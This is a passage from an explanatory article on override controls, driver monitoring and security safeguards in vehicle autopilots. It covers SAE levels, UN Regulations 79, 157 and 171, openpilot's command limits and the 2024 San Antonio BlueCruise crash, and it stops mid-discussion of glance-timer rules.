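# Human override and security safeguards in vehicle autopilots: what is standard, and why it is often put off

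## What is a driving autopilot, and who is meant to be in control?

A driving autopilot is a set of sensors, computers and motors that steers a road vehicle and controls its speed continuously. Some autopilots help a driver who must keep watching the road, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The word is used loosely, and Autopilot, capitalized, was also the name of a Tesla driver-assistance package that the company stopped selling in 2026. Tesla's customers can now subscribe only to a more capable package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Engineers mostly follow the vocabulary of SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses the term "driving automation system".

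The word "continuously" excludes two features from SAE International's definition of driving automation. Conventional cruise control does not count because it holds a set speed whatever happens ahead. Automatic emergency braking does not count because it acts only when a collision is imminent, so the driver's job is the same with or without it. Makers choose their own trigger points for emergency braking, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for autopilots that a driver supervises, offers a guide. It treats a collision as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it. A car at 80 km/h (about 22.2 metres per second) that brakes at exactly that rate needs 22.2² ÷ (2 × 5), or roughly 49 metres, to stop. A stationary lorry 40 metres ahead is therefore an emergency, while one 100 metres ahead is part of ordinary driving, which the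 driver or the autopilot should handle long before emergency braking is needed.

### From sensors to steering

An autopilot repeats the same sequence of steps many times a second, beginning with the sensors. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and ultrasonic sensors cover the last few metres around the car. The mix of sensors varies between designs. MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Mercedes-Benz plans to launch in Germany in the first half of 2027, has ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which all send raw data to a single computer, according to Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany*.

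Raw data are numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image. Perception software turns them into a description of the scene, such as a lorry 60 metres ahead, a closing speed of 5 metres per second, and a lane line half a metre to the left. This step uses machine learning because nobody can write down rules that pick out a lorry from brightness values in every light and all weathers. Engineers instead train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on large collections of images in which people have marked the lorries. Training adjusts the numbers until the program's output matches the marks. The finished network tends to do well on scenes that resemble its training examples. It is hard to predict how it will handle a scene that does not, such as an overturned lorry lying across the lane. It can also fail without warning, because a network that misses the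 lorry outputs an empty lane.

Planning software takes the description, predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, and chooses a path and a speed. If the car should settle 30 metres behind that moving lorry, it must lose 5 metres per second over 30 metres of closing distance. This takes a deceleration of 5² ÷ (2 × 30), or about 0.4 metres per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice. Control software converts the plan into a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake, measures what the car did, and corrects the difference on the next pass.

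An error early in the chain affects every later stage. Planning and control can both work as their engineers intended and still drive the car into an obstacle that perception missed. Some newer designs merge perception and planning into one network trained on recordings of human driving, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect when something goes wrong.

### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

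The chain is much the same whether or not anybody is sitting at the wheel, but the human's job changes. SAE International sorts autopilots by that job, on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation on any road a human could manage). At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, but not both. Levels 2 to 4 differ mainly in who watches the road and who must act when the system fails or meets conditions it cannot handle.

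| Level | Who watches the road | Who must act on a failure | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver, at once and often without a warning | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The driver, after a takeover request | Arcfox Alpha S (L3 Edition), on pilot routes in Beijing |
| 4, driverless system | The system | The system | Waymo's robotaxis |

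An autopilot's level depends little on how skilled it appears. Auto.cz explains in *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz. Zatím však jen v Německu* that a Tesla can in practice drive itself, but the system requires the driver's full attention and the driver is responsible. That makes the system Level 2. SAE International states that observation alone cannot determine a system's level, because the level describes the roles its designers assigned. Makers also advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", but the official scale has neither, and the driver must still watch the road.

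Level 3 is harder to illustrate with a car that is on sale. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024, but neither system is available in the makers' refreshed flagships. BMW withdrew its system in mid-2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class and EQS and has given no date for the successor it is developing, as Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) gives high cost and weak demand as the main reasons, along with slow regulation.

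The activity has moved to China, where the industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars in December 2025, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* describes the cars as approved for sale, but AFPBB News' *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* quotes a Changan manager, Liang Fenghua, as saying that consumers could not yet buy them and could only book a ride through an app. Liang's account deserves more weight, at least for early 2026, because it is more specific and comes from one of the two makers. Other firms are still at the testing stage. Volkswagen's permit in the city of Hefei covers only road tests, as does BYD's new permit, which allows speeds of up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

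At Level 3, a driver may look away but has to remain available to take over. In the Arcfox, closing one's eyes for long, unfastening the seat belt or leaving the seat triggers a takeover request, the system's demand that the driver resume driving, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. SAE International also expects the driver to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. At Level 4, anyone in the car is a passenger and has none of these duties. Thubron, in *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*, puts Waymo's robotaxis, which people hail like taxis, in this class and adds that the public cannot buy them.

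Every Level 2, 3 or 4 system also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. These domains can be very small. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that Drive Pilot in the United States worked only on particular highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. A system's level therefore means little without its domain. A Level 4 shuttle on one campus route has a higher level than a Level 2 system that works on most roads in a country, but it solves a much smaller problem.

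The levels of driving automation do not determine who pays after a crash. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards. In China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026), the Chinese official Liu Fawang says responsibility at Level 3 can fall on the driver, the carmaker or the system's supplier. Liu's account seems safer as a general statement, since SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, and liability depends on each country's law.

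Another limit of the levels, more important for safety, is that they describe the role a person is supposed to play, whether or not the person plays it. Under SAE International's definitions, somebody who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car is still the driver, even though nobody is in control for those seconds. UNECE expects this gap between the driver's assigned role and actual behaviour to widen as systems improve, because drivers who rarely see a mistake come to trust the system and supervise it less.

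### Four safeguards on one stretch of highway

A car is travelling at 80 km/h on a motorway with its autopilot engaged. It is approaching roadworks, where a crew has painted temporary lane lines across the old ones. Several different things can go wrong here, and each needs its own safeguard.

Suppose first that the perception software follows the old lane line and the car drifts towards a concrete barrier. No part has broken and no warning sounds. The driver sees the barrier and turns the wheel, which helps only if the driver's action overrides the software's command. For Level 2 systems, UNECE defines an override as any driver action on the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission that temporarily intervenes on the system's assistance. Override is very valuable because it lets the driver correct errors that the software cannot detect, but the driver must be watching the road to notice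 them.

A driver who is looking at a phone can still override the autopilot with the steering wheel, but may not turn it in time. A driver monitoring system therefore uses a camera aimed at the face, or sensors in the wheel, to assess whether the driver is ready to act, and issues a warning if not. At Level 2, it should check that the driver's eyes are on the road. At Level 3, it should check that the driver is awake, in the seat and able to respond. UNECE acknowledges that these systems detect physical signs of inattention and cannot tell whether a driver who faces the road is thinking about it.

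In a third version, the software recognises the roadworks as outside its operational design domain and issues a takeover request, but the driver has fainted. Override and monitoring can no longer help, so the car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre, a stop or pull-over that the system performs by itself when it cannot continue and no human takes over. At launch, Drive Pilot gave the driver at most ten seconds to respond before it began an emergency stop within its lane (Green Car Congress, *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving*, 2022). At the system's original top speed of 60 km/h, the car travels about 167 metres in ten seconds, and it must drive that distance safely even though something has already gone wrong. Mercedes-Benz therefore duplicated the brakes, the steering and the power supply. Supervised systems have a simpler version of this function,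 since UNECE requires a Level 2 car to stop if its driver ignores the warnings.

Finally, suppose the lane lines are clear and the driver is alert, but somebody has installed forged software that makes the car swerve. The security baseline is the minimum set of protections against such tampering. It includes signed software, so the car rejects code from anyone but the maker; separate networks, so a break-in through the entertainment system does not reach the brakes; and a process for finding and fixing flaws after sale.

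The forged software shows the difference between safety and security. Safety engineering deals with unintended faults and misjudgements, while security deals with an opponent who searches for a weak point and chooses when to attack. Engineers can estimate how often a steering motor fails and fit a spare, on the reasonable assumption that both will rarely fail together. A spare is much less useful against an opponent, because the same attack will work on two computers that run the same flawed code. Where software carries out the override, the monitoring and the emergency stop, an attacker who controls that software may be able to disable all of them. A car can therefore be very safe against unintended faults and still depend entirely on its security to stay safe.

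### What counts as putting a safeguard off

With an over-the-air update, a software change sent wirelessly, a carmaker can add features to a car years after selling it. Mercedes-Benz will deliver MB.Drive Assist Pro this way to owners whose cars have the right hardware, Fakti.bg reports. Carmakers can also use these updates to add missing safeguards, which is useful when engineers discover a flaw but also makes it easier to release a feature before its safeguard is ready.

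A safety case, by contrast, is a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A maker might claim that the car will stop safely if its driver does not respond, and support the claim with track tests and an analysis of what happens when a brake circuit fails. If the car has no such function, the gap in the argument should be visible before the car is sold. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN rules for automated driving systems adopted in June 2026 take this approach.

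Deferral means testing or selling a feature before fitting or switching on a safeguard that was known and available at the time. If nobody had yet thought of the safeguard, or nobody could yet build it, the firm did not defer it, though its absence may still be a reason to regret the release.

A crash alone does not prove that the firm knew of the safeguard, or that it could have used it before the feature reached public roads. Good evidence would be dated and would show both. Examples are an internal message that discusses the safeguard and sets it aside, or a component that the company installed in the car but kept switched off. A rival's car sold with the same safeguard in the same year shows that the safeguard was available, but not that the part would have fitted the firm's design. A later over-the-air update is weaker evidence, because it proves that the hardware could support the safeguard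 by the date of the update, but not that the software was ready at launch.

Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, says that not every customer will pay for the extra sensors and safety architecture that Level 3 needs, according to Auto.cz, and BMW now concentrates on Level 2. This does not seem to be deferral, because BMW withdrew the permission to look away together with the equipment that made looking away tolerable. It would be deferral if a maker sold a Level 2 system, knew that its drivers were treating it as Level 3, and left out a monitoring camera that it could have fitted.

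A few well-documented cases can show that firms have put off safeguards, but it is harder to establish how often this happens. That would also require counting the releases in which firms did not put them off. Crash investigations and lawsuits begin with failures, and hardly anyone writes a report on a feature that shipped with all its safeguards working.

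## How does a driver take control back from the system?

A driver can take control back from an autopilot by braking, turning the steering wheel or pressing a cancel button. A supervised system needs these controls because its perception software makes mistakes that its designers did not foresee and that the software cannot detect, such as following the old lane line in the roadworks example.

The driver of a Level 2 car is also responsible for where it goes, which would be hard to justify if the driver could not steer it. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, reflects this. It allows driver-assistance steering only if the driver can deliberately override it at any time, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

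One objection is that people make poor emergency backups. The essay *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that nobody can react instantly to a rare error after long stretches without one, and that telling drivers to pay attention will not change this. The objection seems right, but it is a reason to add other safeguards rather than remove the override, since at Level 2 nothing else in the car is likely to correct an error that the software has missed. The case for an unconditional override is weaker at Level 3, where the system is supposed to drive by itself and the person who grabs the wheel may have been watching a film a second earlier.

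### How the car recognises an override

The brake pedal is easy to interpret, since drivers rarely press it except to slow down. A cancel button is just as clear, although pressing it doesn't slow or turn the car. The accelerator is ambiguous because a driver may press it to take over or only to go a little faster for a few seconds.

Steering is the hardest input to interpret because many drivers rest their hands on the wheel while the system steers. To distinguish a resting hand from a deliberate turn, the car usually measures torque, or twisting force. A slim metal bar in the steering column twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel, and a sensor measures the angle. If the bar needs 2 newton metres of torque for each degree of twist, a reading of 1.5 degrees means the driver is applying 3 newton metres. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a force of 3 ÷ 0.19, or about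 16 newtons, at the rim. The software treats any torque above a threshold as an override.

Suppose the designers set the threshold at 2 newton metres. A force of 10.5 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, is enough to trigger an override. A relaxed forearm hanging from one side of the wheel can weigh more than that, so a driver might switch the system off without intending to take over, and may not notice that nobody is steering.

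When the force needed to override the system is set high, the controller steers against any lighter push, as it would against a gust of wind. The driver then pushes harder until the system suddenly lets go, and the built-up force can swing the car further than the driver intended. Designers can also require the push to last for a minimum time, which filters out jolts from potholes. But a car at 110 km/h covers about 15 metres in half a second, so even a short delay matters in an emergency.

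Under Regulation 79, the driver must never need more than 50 newtons of force to override lane keeping, a commanded lane change, or a corrective or emergency steering action. On the same 19-centimetre wheel, this is 9.5 newton metres, or about the weight of a five-kilogram bag held at the rim. Carmakers and their suppliers tested the figure, and all participants agreed that people could easily handle it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *OICA-CLEPA bench study*. This is reasonable evidence that 50 newtons is not too heavy, but weaker evidence about emergencies, because people who test a force on a bench know that it is coming, and the industry that ran the test also had to meet the limit.

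### When there is no shaft between the wheel and the tyres

In most cars a steel shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, but the electric motor that assists the steering can exert more torque than the driver can. Drivers can override an autopilot in practice because steering suppliers limit how much torque it may request, usually according to the car's speed. The limit is higher at low speeds because parking takes far more torque than a gentle correction on a motorway. If a faulty device reported 8 km/h to the steering unit while the car was travelling at 110 km/h, the unit might apply parking-level torque that the driver could not resist.

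Steer-by-wire removes the shaft that connects the steering wheel to the front wheels. Sensors read the angle of the steering wheel, a computer sends commands to motors at the front wheels, and another motor provides the resistance that the driver feels. The driver can override the autopilot's steering only if the software gives the driver's input priority, however hard they turn the wheel.

Regulators long required a mechanical link because they considered a strong enough one not liable to fail. United Nations Regulation 79 now allows steering without one (steer-by-wire) but requires backups. After a failure in the path that carries the driver's commands, the steering must still perform as if intact (clause 5.3.3.2). If the power source for that path fails, stored energy must be enough for at least 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h, with loops 40 metres across (clause 5.3.3.3), which is about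 6 kilometres, or 36 minutes, of continuous turning. If the steering and brakes share a power source and it fails, the steering has priority (clause 5.3.1.4).

The rules have kept changing as vehicle designs change. The UN forum that writes them clarified its steer-by-wire provisions in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 13 to the 03 series of amendments* (2025). In March 2026 it adopted further amendments that allow approval of automated vehicles with no manual controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

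### What the United Nations requires at Levels 2 and 3

Regulation 79 applies to steering functions that a driver supervises. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It defines an override as a driver input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active (clause 2.13). An override is therefore different from a switch-off, although one often leads to the other.

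| Question | Regulation 79, supervised steering | Regulation 157, Level 3 lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| How hard must the driver steer? | At most 50 N (5.1.6.1.3, 5.1.6.2.8, 5.6.2.1.3, 5.6.4.3) | No fixed figure; the maker must justify a threshold of force and duration (6.3.1) |
| What guards against accidental override? | The driver's action must be deliberate (5.1.6) | Thresholds for the wheel, pedals and indicator (6.3.1, 6.3.4, 6.3.5) |
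| How does the driver switch the system off? | With a single action (5.6.2.1.2, 5.6.4.2.4) | With a control protected against accidental use, such as a double press, while steering (6.2.4) |
| When must a takeover request escalate? | Not applicable, since the driver is already supervising | Within 4 seconds (5.4.3.2) |
| When may a minimal risk manoeuvre start? | Not applicable | After at least 10 seconds without a response, or at once after a severe failure (5.4.4.1, 5.4.4.1.1) |

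The 50-newton limit does not cover every Level 2 car on its own, because the 2018 text of Regulation 79 excluded systems that hold a lane for long periods without driver input. The UN has since written Regulation 171 for such systems, and in November 2025 it adopted an amendment to make sure they comply with that regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 14 to the 03 series of amendments* (2024).

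At Level 3, the steering threshold must vary with the driver's attentiveness, which the car judges from gaze and head movement (clause 6.3.1.1). A carmaker could therefore accept a light push from a driver who is looking at the road and require a longer one from one who has turned towards the back seat. This sensibly avoids the dilemma of a fixed threshold, but it makes override depend on a camera as well as a torque sensor.

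The ten-second figure is a minimum wait, not a deadline for the driver. United Nations Regulation 157 permits speeds of up to 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, for systems that can change lanes during an emergency stop. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds if it does not slow down. It must then aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared (clause 5.5.2), which takes another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4), or 163 metres. The system therefore has to drive for about half a kilometre after requesting a takeover. For a planned handover, such as at a motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before the handover point (clause 5.4.2.1). For roadworks it has no advance information about, it must make the request as soon as it detects them (clause 5.4.2.2).

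A driver can take control back without waiting for a takeover request. Pressing the brake harder than the system is braking overrides its speed control (clause 6.3.2). If the driver is also holding the wheel, the whole system switches off (clause 6.2.5.1). If not, the system stays on and issues a takeover request once the press passes a threshold (clause 6.3.4). Requiring the driver to hold the wheel prevents an accidental press of the brake from leaving the car with nobody steering.

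Clause 6.3.6 is harder to reconcile with the case for override, because it lets the system reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This clearly helps if a driver wakes up startled and swerves towards a lorry. But the detection relies on the same sensors whose errors the driver may be trying to correct. If the system has missed an obstacle ahead and wrongly detects a car in the next lane, it could resist the swerve that would prevent a crash. The exception is easier to defend at Level 3 than at Level 2, but its value depends on false detections being much rarer than bad swerves. The regulation leaves each maker and approval authority to assess whether they are.

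### An example with public code: openpilot

The company comma.ai sells a device that owners can add to their cars to replace the built-in driver assistance. Its software, openpilot, is a Level 2 system, and anybody can read the code. In its documentation page *Safety*, comma.ai sets two main requirements. The first is that the driver must always be able to retake manual control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button. Neither action requires the driver to overpower the steering motor. The second is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely.

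The limits on sudden movement have to work even when the driving software is wrong. In openpilot, a neural network predicts the car's path directly from camera images, and nobody can prove that it will never produce a violent swerve. The safety checks therefore run in a separate, much smaller program on panda, an interface between the driving computer and the car. This program compares each command with fixed limits before passing it on. Engineers can test these few rules far more thoroughly than the network, and an error in the network does not change them.

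Comma.ai follows two international standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, for its limits. It states that 0.9 seconds of maximum steering would move the car one metre sideways. This figure can be checked against the limits in Regulation 79 (clause 5.6.2.1.3). The regulation caps sideways acceleration at 3 metres per second squared, and caps jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, at an average of 5 metres per second cubed over any half-second.

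If a car is travelling straight and the software begins to steer as hard as these limits allow, with the acceleration building up evenly, the car moves 0.78 metres sideways in one second. The acceleration reaches the cap after 0.6 seconds, by which time the car has moved 5 × 0.6³ ÷ 6 = 0.18 metres and is moving sideways at 0.9 metres per second. In the remaining 0.4 seconds it moves another 0.9 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.4² ÷ 2 = 0.60 metres.

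The half-second average also permits a more abrupt case, in which the acceleration jumps to 2.5 metres per second squared at once and, half a second later, to 3. The car would then move 0.31 metres in the first half-second and 1.00 metre in the next, 1.31 metres in total. It would pass the one-metre mark after 0.88 seconds. This matches comma.ai's figure after rounding, which suggests that the company used the same limits and the same worst case. Real tyres and motors cannot produce an instant jump, so a real car would probably fall between the two results.

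A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. After one second, it would be just inside the line in the gentler version and almost half a metre over it in the abrupt one. In both versions, it would still be moving sideways when the driver began to correct it. According to comma.ai, driver alertness is necessary but not sufficient. These limits give an alert driver a reasonable chance to recover, but they cannot keep the car in its lane while somebody looks up from a phone.

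Safety engineers call this chance of recovery "controllability" and use it to judge how dangerous a fault is. Monkhouse, in a thesis on the safety of automated driving, says the concept needs re-examining when a person and a system share control. The calculation above illustrates why, since the same one-metre drift may be easy to correct for a driver who is already steering but very hard for one who first has to work out what is happening.

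Limits on the acceleration and jerk that the system can command give the driver time to override it, but they don't block every unsafe command. A car can drift slowly and smoothly into a concrete barrier without exceeding any of these limits, and only the driver's override can stop it.

Users can also change the system's code when it is public, which makes safeguards harder to maintain. The company tells people who publish modified versions not to weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. It bans those who do, and their users, from its servers. The ban may discourage such changes, but a modified copy can still drive a car.

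In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into comma.ai's product. NHTSA linked the device to five crashes that killed three people, according to TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes*. An open investigation does not establish that override or the command limits failed in any of these crashes. It is at least as plausible that the driver never pressed the brake, which would be consistent with comma.ai's two rules.

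### Partial override and mode confusion

A driver can also override one part of an autopilot while the rest keeps working. In some Level 2 cars, pressing the accelerator stops the system from braking for traffic ahead but leaves the automatic steering on. Because the wheel still moves by itself, the driver may reasonably feel that the autopilot is still in control. At 80 km/h, a driver who keeps a foot on the pedal and looks down for three seconds travels 67 metres while neither the driver nor the system is ready to brake. In the 2019 Florida crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a Tesla driver had his foot on the accelerator while Autopilot steered.

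One remedy is to switch the whole system off when the driver presses the accelerator. This makes the division of work clear, but a driver who only wanted a little more speed also loses automatic steering. At Level 3, Regulation 157 instead lets the driver override the speed control with the accelerator, but this must not stop the system from meeting its safety requirements (clause 6.3.3). A firm enough press triggers a takeover request (clause 6.3.4), so the combination of manual speed and automatic steering cannot continue unnoticed for long.

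Partial override is dangerous mainly because it can cause mode confusion, where the driver misunderstands what the system is doing. A driver may think that the system is braking when it is not, or switch off one function without realising that another has taken over. To prevent the second mistake, Regulation 157 prohibits a Level 3 system from handing over automatically to any other function that continues to steer or control speed, although emergency braking must stay available (clause 6.2.6).

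Slight steering corrections can cause the same confusion. A driver passing a wide lorry may want to move half a metre to the left and then let the system continue. Some systems allow this, which researchers call cooperative or shared steering. Others stop steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel. If the driver then lets go, believing the system is still on, nobody is steering. At 110 km/h, a car pointed one degree off the lane's direction drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and would use up the 0.85-metre margin in 1.6 seconds.

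In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined how this design choice affects drivers. Alexandra Mueller and her colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation in Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept helping when the driver steered within the lane, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped. Each pair included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so the comparison was not simply between hands-free and hands-on cars.

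The researchers showed owners a video of a gentle steering correction and asked how their own car would respond. Most owners, whichever system they had, thought it would stay on and keep helping. Many Tesla and General Motors owners were wrong about this. The Tesla system stayed off until the driver switched it on again. The General Motors system could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a further delay.

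Owners then watched three motorway scenes filmed from the driver's position. The road was empty in the first. In the second, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in the third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. The researchers asked whether the owners would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

| Scene | Owners with shared steering, compared with the others: would steer to one side | Would keep their hands off the wheel |
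|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Pickup on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Mueller suggests that drivers may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time, though she acknowledges there could be many other reasons. Her explanation is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it because the owners chose their own cars, and people who buy a Ford may differ from people who buy a Tesla in ways that affect how they drive. The owners also watched a video and said what they would do, which may not match what they do at 110 km/h.

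The answers about hands are more persuasive than the answers about steering. The gap in willingness to steer was largest on the empty road, where there was nothing to avoid, so it may partly reflect a general habit of adjusting the car's position. The two groups answered alike about their hands on the empty road and diverged only when the pickup appeared, which a difference in general driving habits would not easily explain. That pattern fits better with the idea that a system that tolerates small corrections makes drivers readier to take hold of the wheel when something looks wrong.

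## How does the car check that the driver is ready to take over?

Driver monitoring systems exist because an override helps only a driver who has noticed that something is wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators must then watch a process that rarely fails and step in when it does, using skills they have not practiced much recently. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for much more than half an hour. A Level 2 car puts an ordinary driver in this position without a control-room operator's training.

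### How well people supervise a machine that rarely fails

People miss more hazards when they don't expect any. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviews the evidence. In one laboratory study, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and older participants needed about 0.45 seconds of footage to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, while younger ones needed about 0.25 seconds. In another study, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and participants who had a brief view missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. Driving on a quiet motorway with a working autopilot is much closer to the second study, because hazards are rare.

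A long glance away from the road also slows the driver's response after they look back. Horrey and Wickens tested this in a simulator, where a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just as the driver looked up. After glances inside the car of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and did not crash. The participants were driving manually, so the results may understate the delay for someone who is only supervising an autopilot.

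Studies on real roads have had similar results. NTSB cites several in which drivers used phones and screens more, and looked away for longer, with partial automation than without it. In one, Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed ten drivers of a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. By the end, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The sample was very small, but a later study by Reagan's group suggests that the problem grows as the technology improves. Drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same maker.

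Even a driver who watches the road may fail to act. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable autopilot on a test track, with reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in plain view. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, so a gaze camera would probably have rated them all as attentive. They apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

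At Level 3, the driver may look away, so how long they need to take over matters more than where they are looking. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The slowest would not have been ready when Regulation 157's ten-second minimum ran out. Because the drivers had no reason to hurry, this range applies more to planned handovers than to emergencies. At Level 2, the driver's task is harder in one way, because the car may never ask them to take over.

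### Hands or eyes

The older way to check on a driver uses the torque sensor in the steering column. If the sensor measures no twisting force for some time, the software assumes that nobody is holding the wheel. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, uses this check in a mode that requires hands on the wheel, and gives the first warning after 15 seconds without any force.

Measuring torque on the steering wheel is cheap because the sensor is already there, but holding the wheel is a poor measure of attention. A driver can hold it while reading a message. On a straight road, a careful driver may hold it so lightly that the sensor registers nothing and the car gives an unnecessary warning. The NTSB has urged carmakers since 2017 to find a better measure, following a fatal crash of a Tesla that relied on torque.

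A camera measures attention more directly. It sits near the steering wheel, usually with infrared lamps so that it works at night, and films the driver's face. Software locates the eyes and head, estimates the direction of gaze, and works out which part of the car or the view outside the driver is looking at. Ford divides these areas into zones such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the windscreen.

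The estimate of where the driver is looking can be off by up to 4.1 degrees with Ford's camera. At the lower edge of the windscreen, about 90 centimetres from the driver's eyes, that is an error of 6.6 centimetres, enough to confuse the road with the top of the dashboard. Fifty metres down the road, it is about 3.6 metres, the width of a lane. The camera can therefore show that the driver is facing the road, but it may not show whether the driver is looking at a stopped car or at the empty lane beside it.

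### From the first warning to a stopped car

Drivers sometimes have to look away, for example to check a mirror, and a sudden stop on a motorway is dangerous. Monitoring systems therefore escalate in steps. BlueCruise issues its first alert after the driver has looked away for 5 seconds. A driver who is looking at the instruments gets a visual message, followed by a chime 3 seconds later if the message has no effect. A driver who is looking anywhere else gets the chime at once. The system then adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to 10 km/h, or to a standstill if it cannot detect the lane lines.

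UN Regulation 171 sets the latest permitted time for each step. The table shows how the limits published by UNECE apply to a driver who looks away and does not respond while the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | Step that the system must have taken |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration |
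| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to steer without assistance at once |
| 18 seconds | Begin the response to an unavailable driver, which brings the car to a stop |

At 110 km/h the car covers 550 metres in those 18 seconds. Makers may act sooner or skip steps.

The system follows a separate sequence when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The first request to put them back comes after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is not looking away. A stronger request follows within 10 seconds, and the stopping response within another 10, for a total of 25 to 30 seconds. If a driver lets the car reach the stopping response more than once, the system must lock the driver out until the car is next started.

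The rules are much less exact about a driver who keeps looking away for a second or two at a time. A glance at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count as renewed attention. UNECE also requires makers to have some strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road, but leaves the details to them. A crash in Texas shows why the details of that strategy matter.

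### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 120 km/h on Interstate 10 in San Antonio with hands-free BlueCruise switched on. A Honda CR-V was stopped in its lane. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, although its driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas threshold for intoxication. The road was lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Another motorist had just changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the collision killed the Honda's driver.

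The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car stored the direction of his gaze five times a second for the last five seconds, so each duration below is accurate only to about 0.2 seconds. The table shows how two rules apply to this sequence, with both counts starting at zero.

Ford's timer alerts the driver after 5 seconds of looking away from the road, and any look back of at least 0.2 seconds resets it. The rule from Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, adds up the time spent looking away. In the version that NTSB cites, the system must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a look at the road of at least 2 seconds resets the total.

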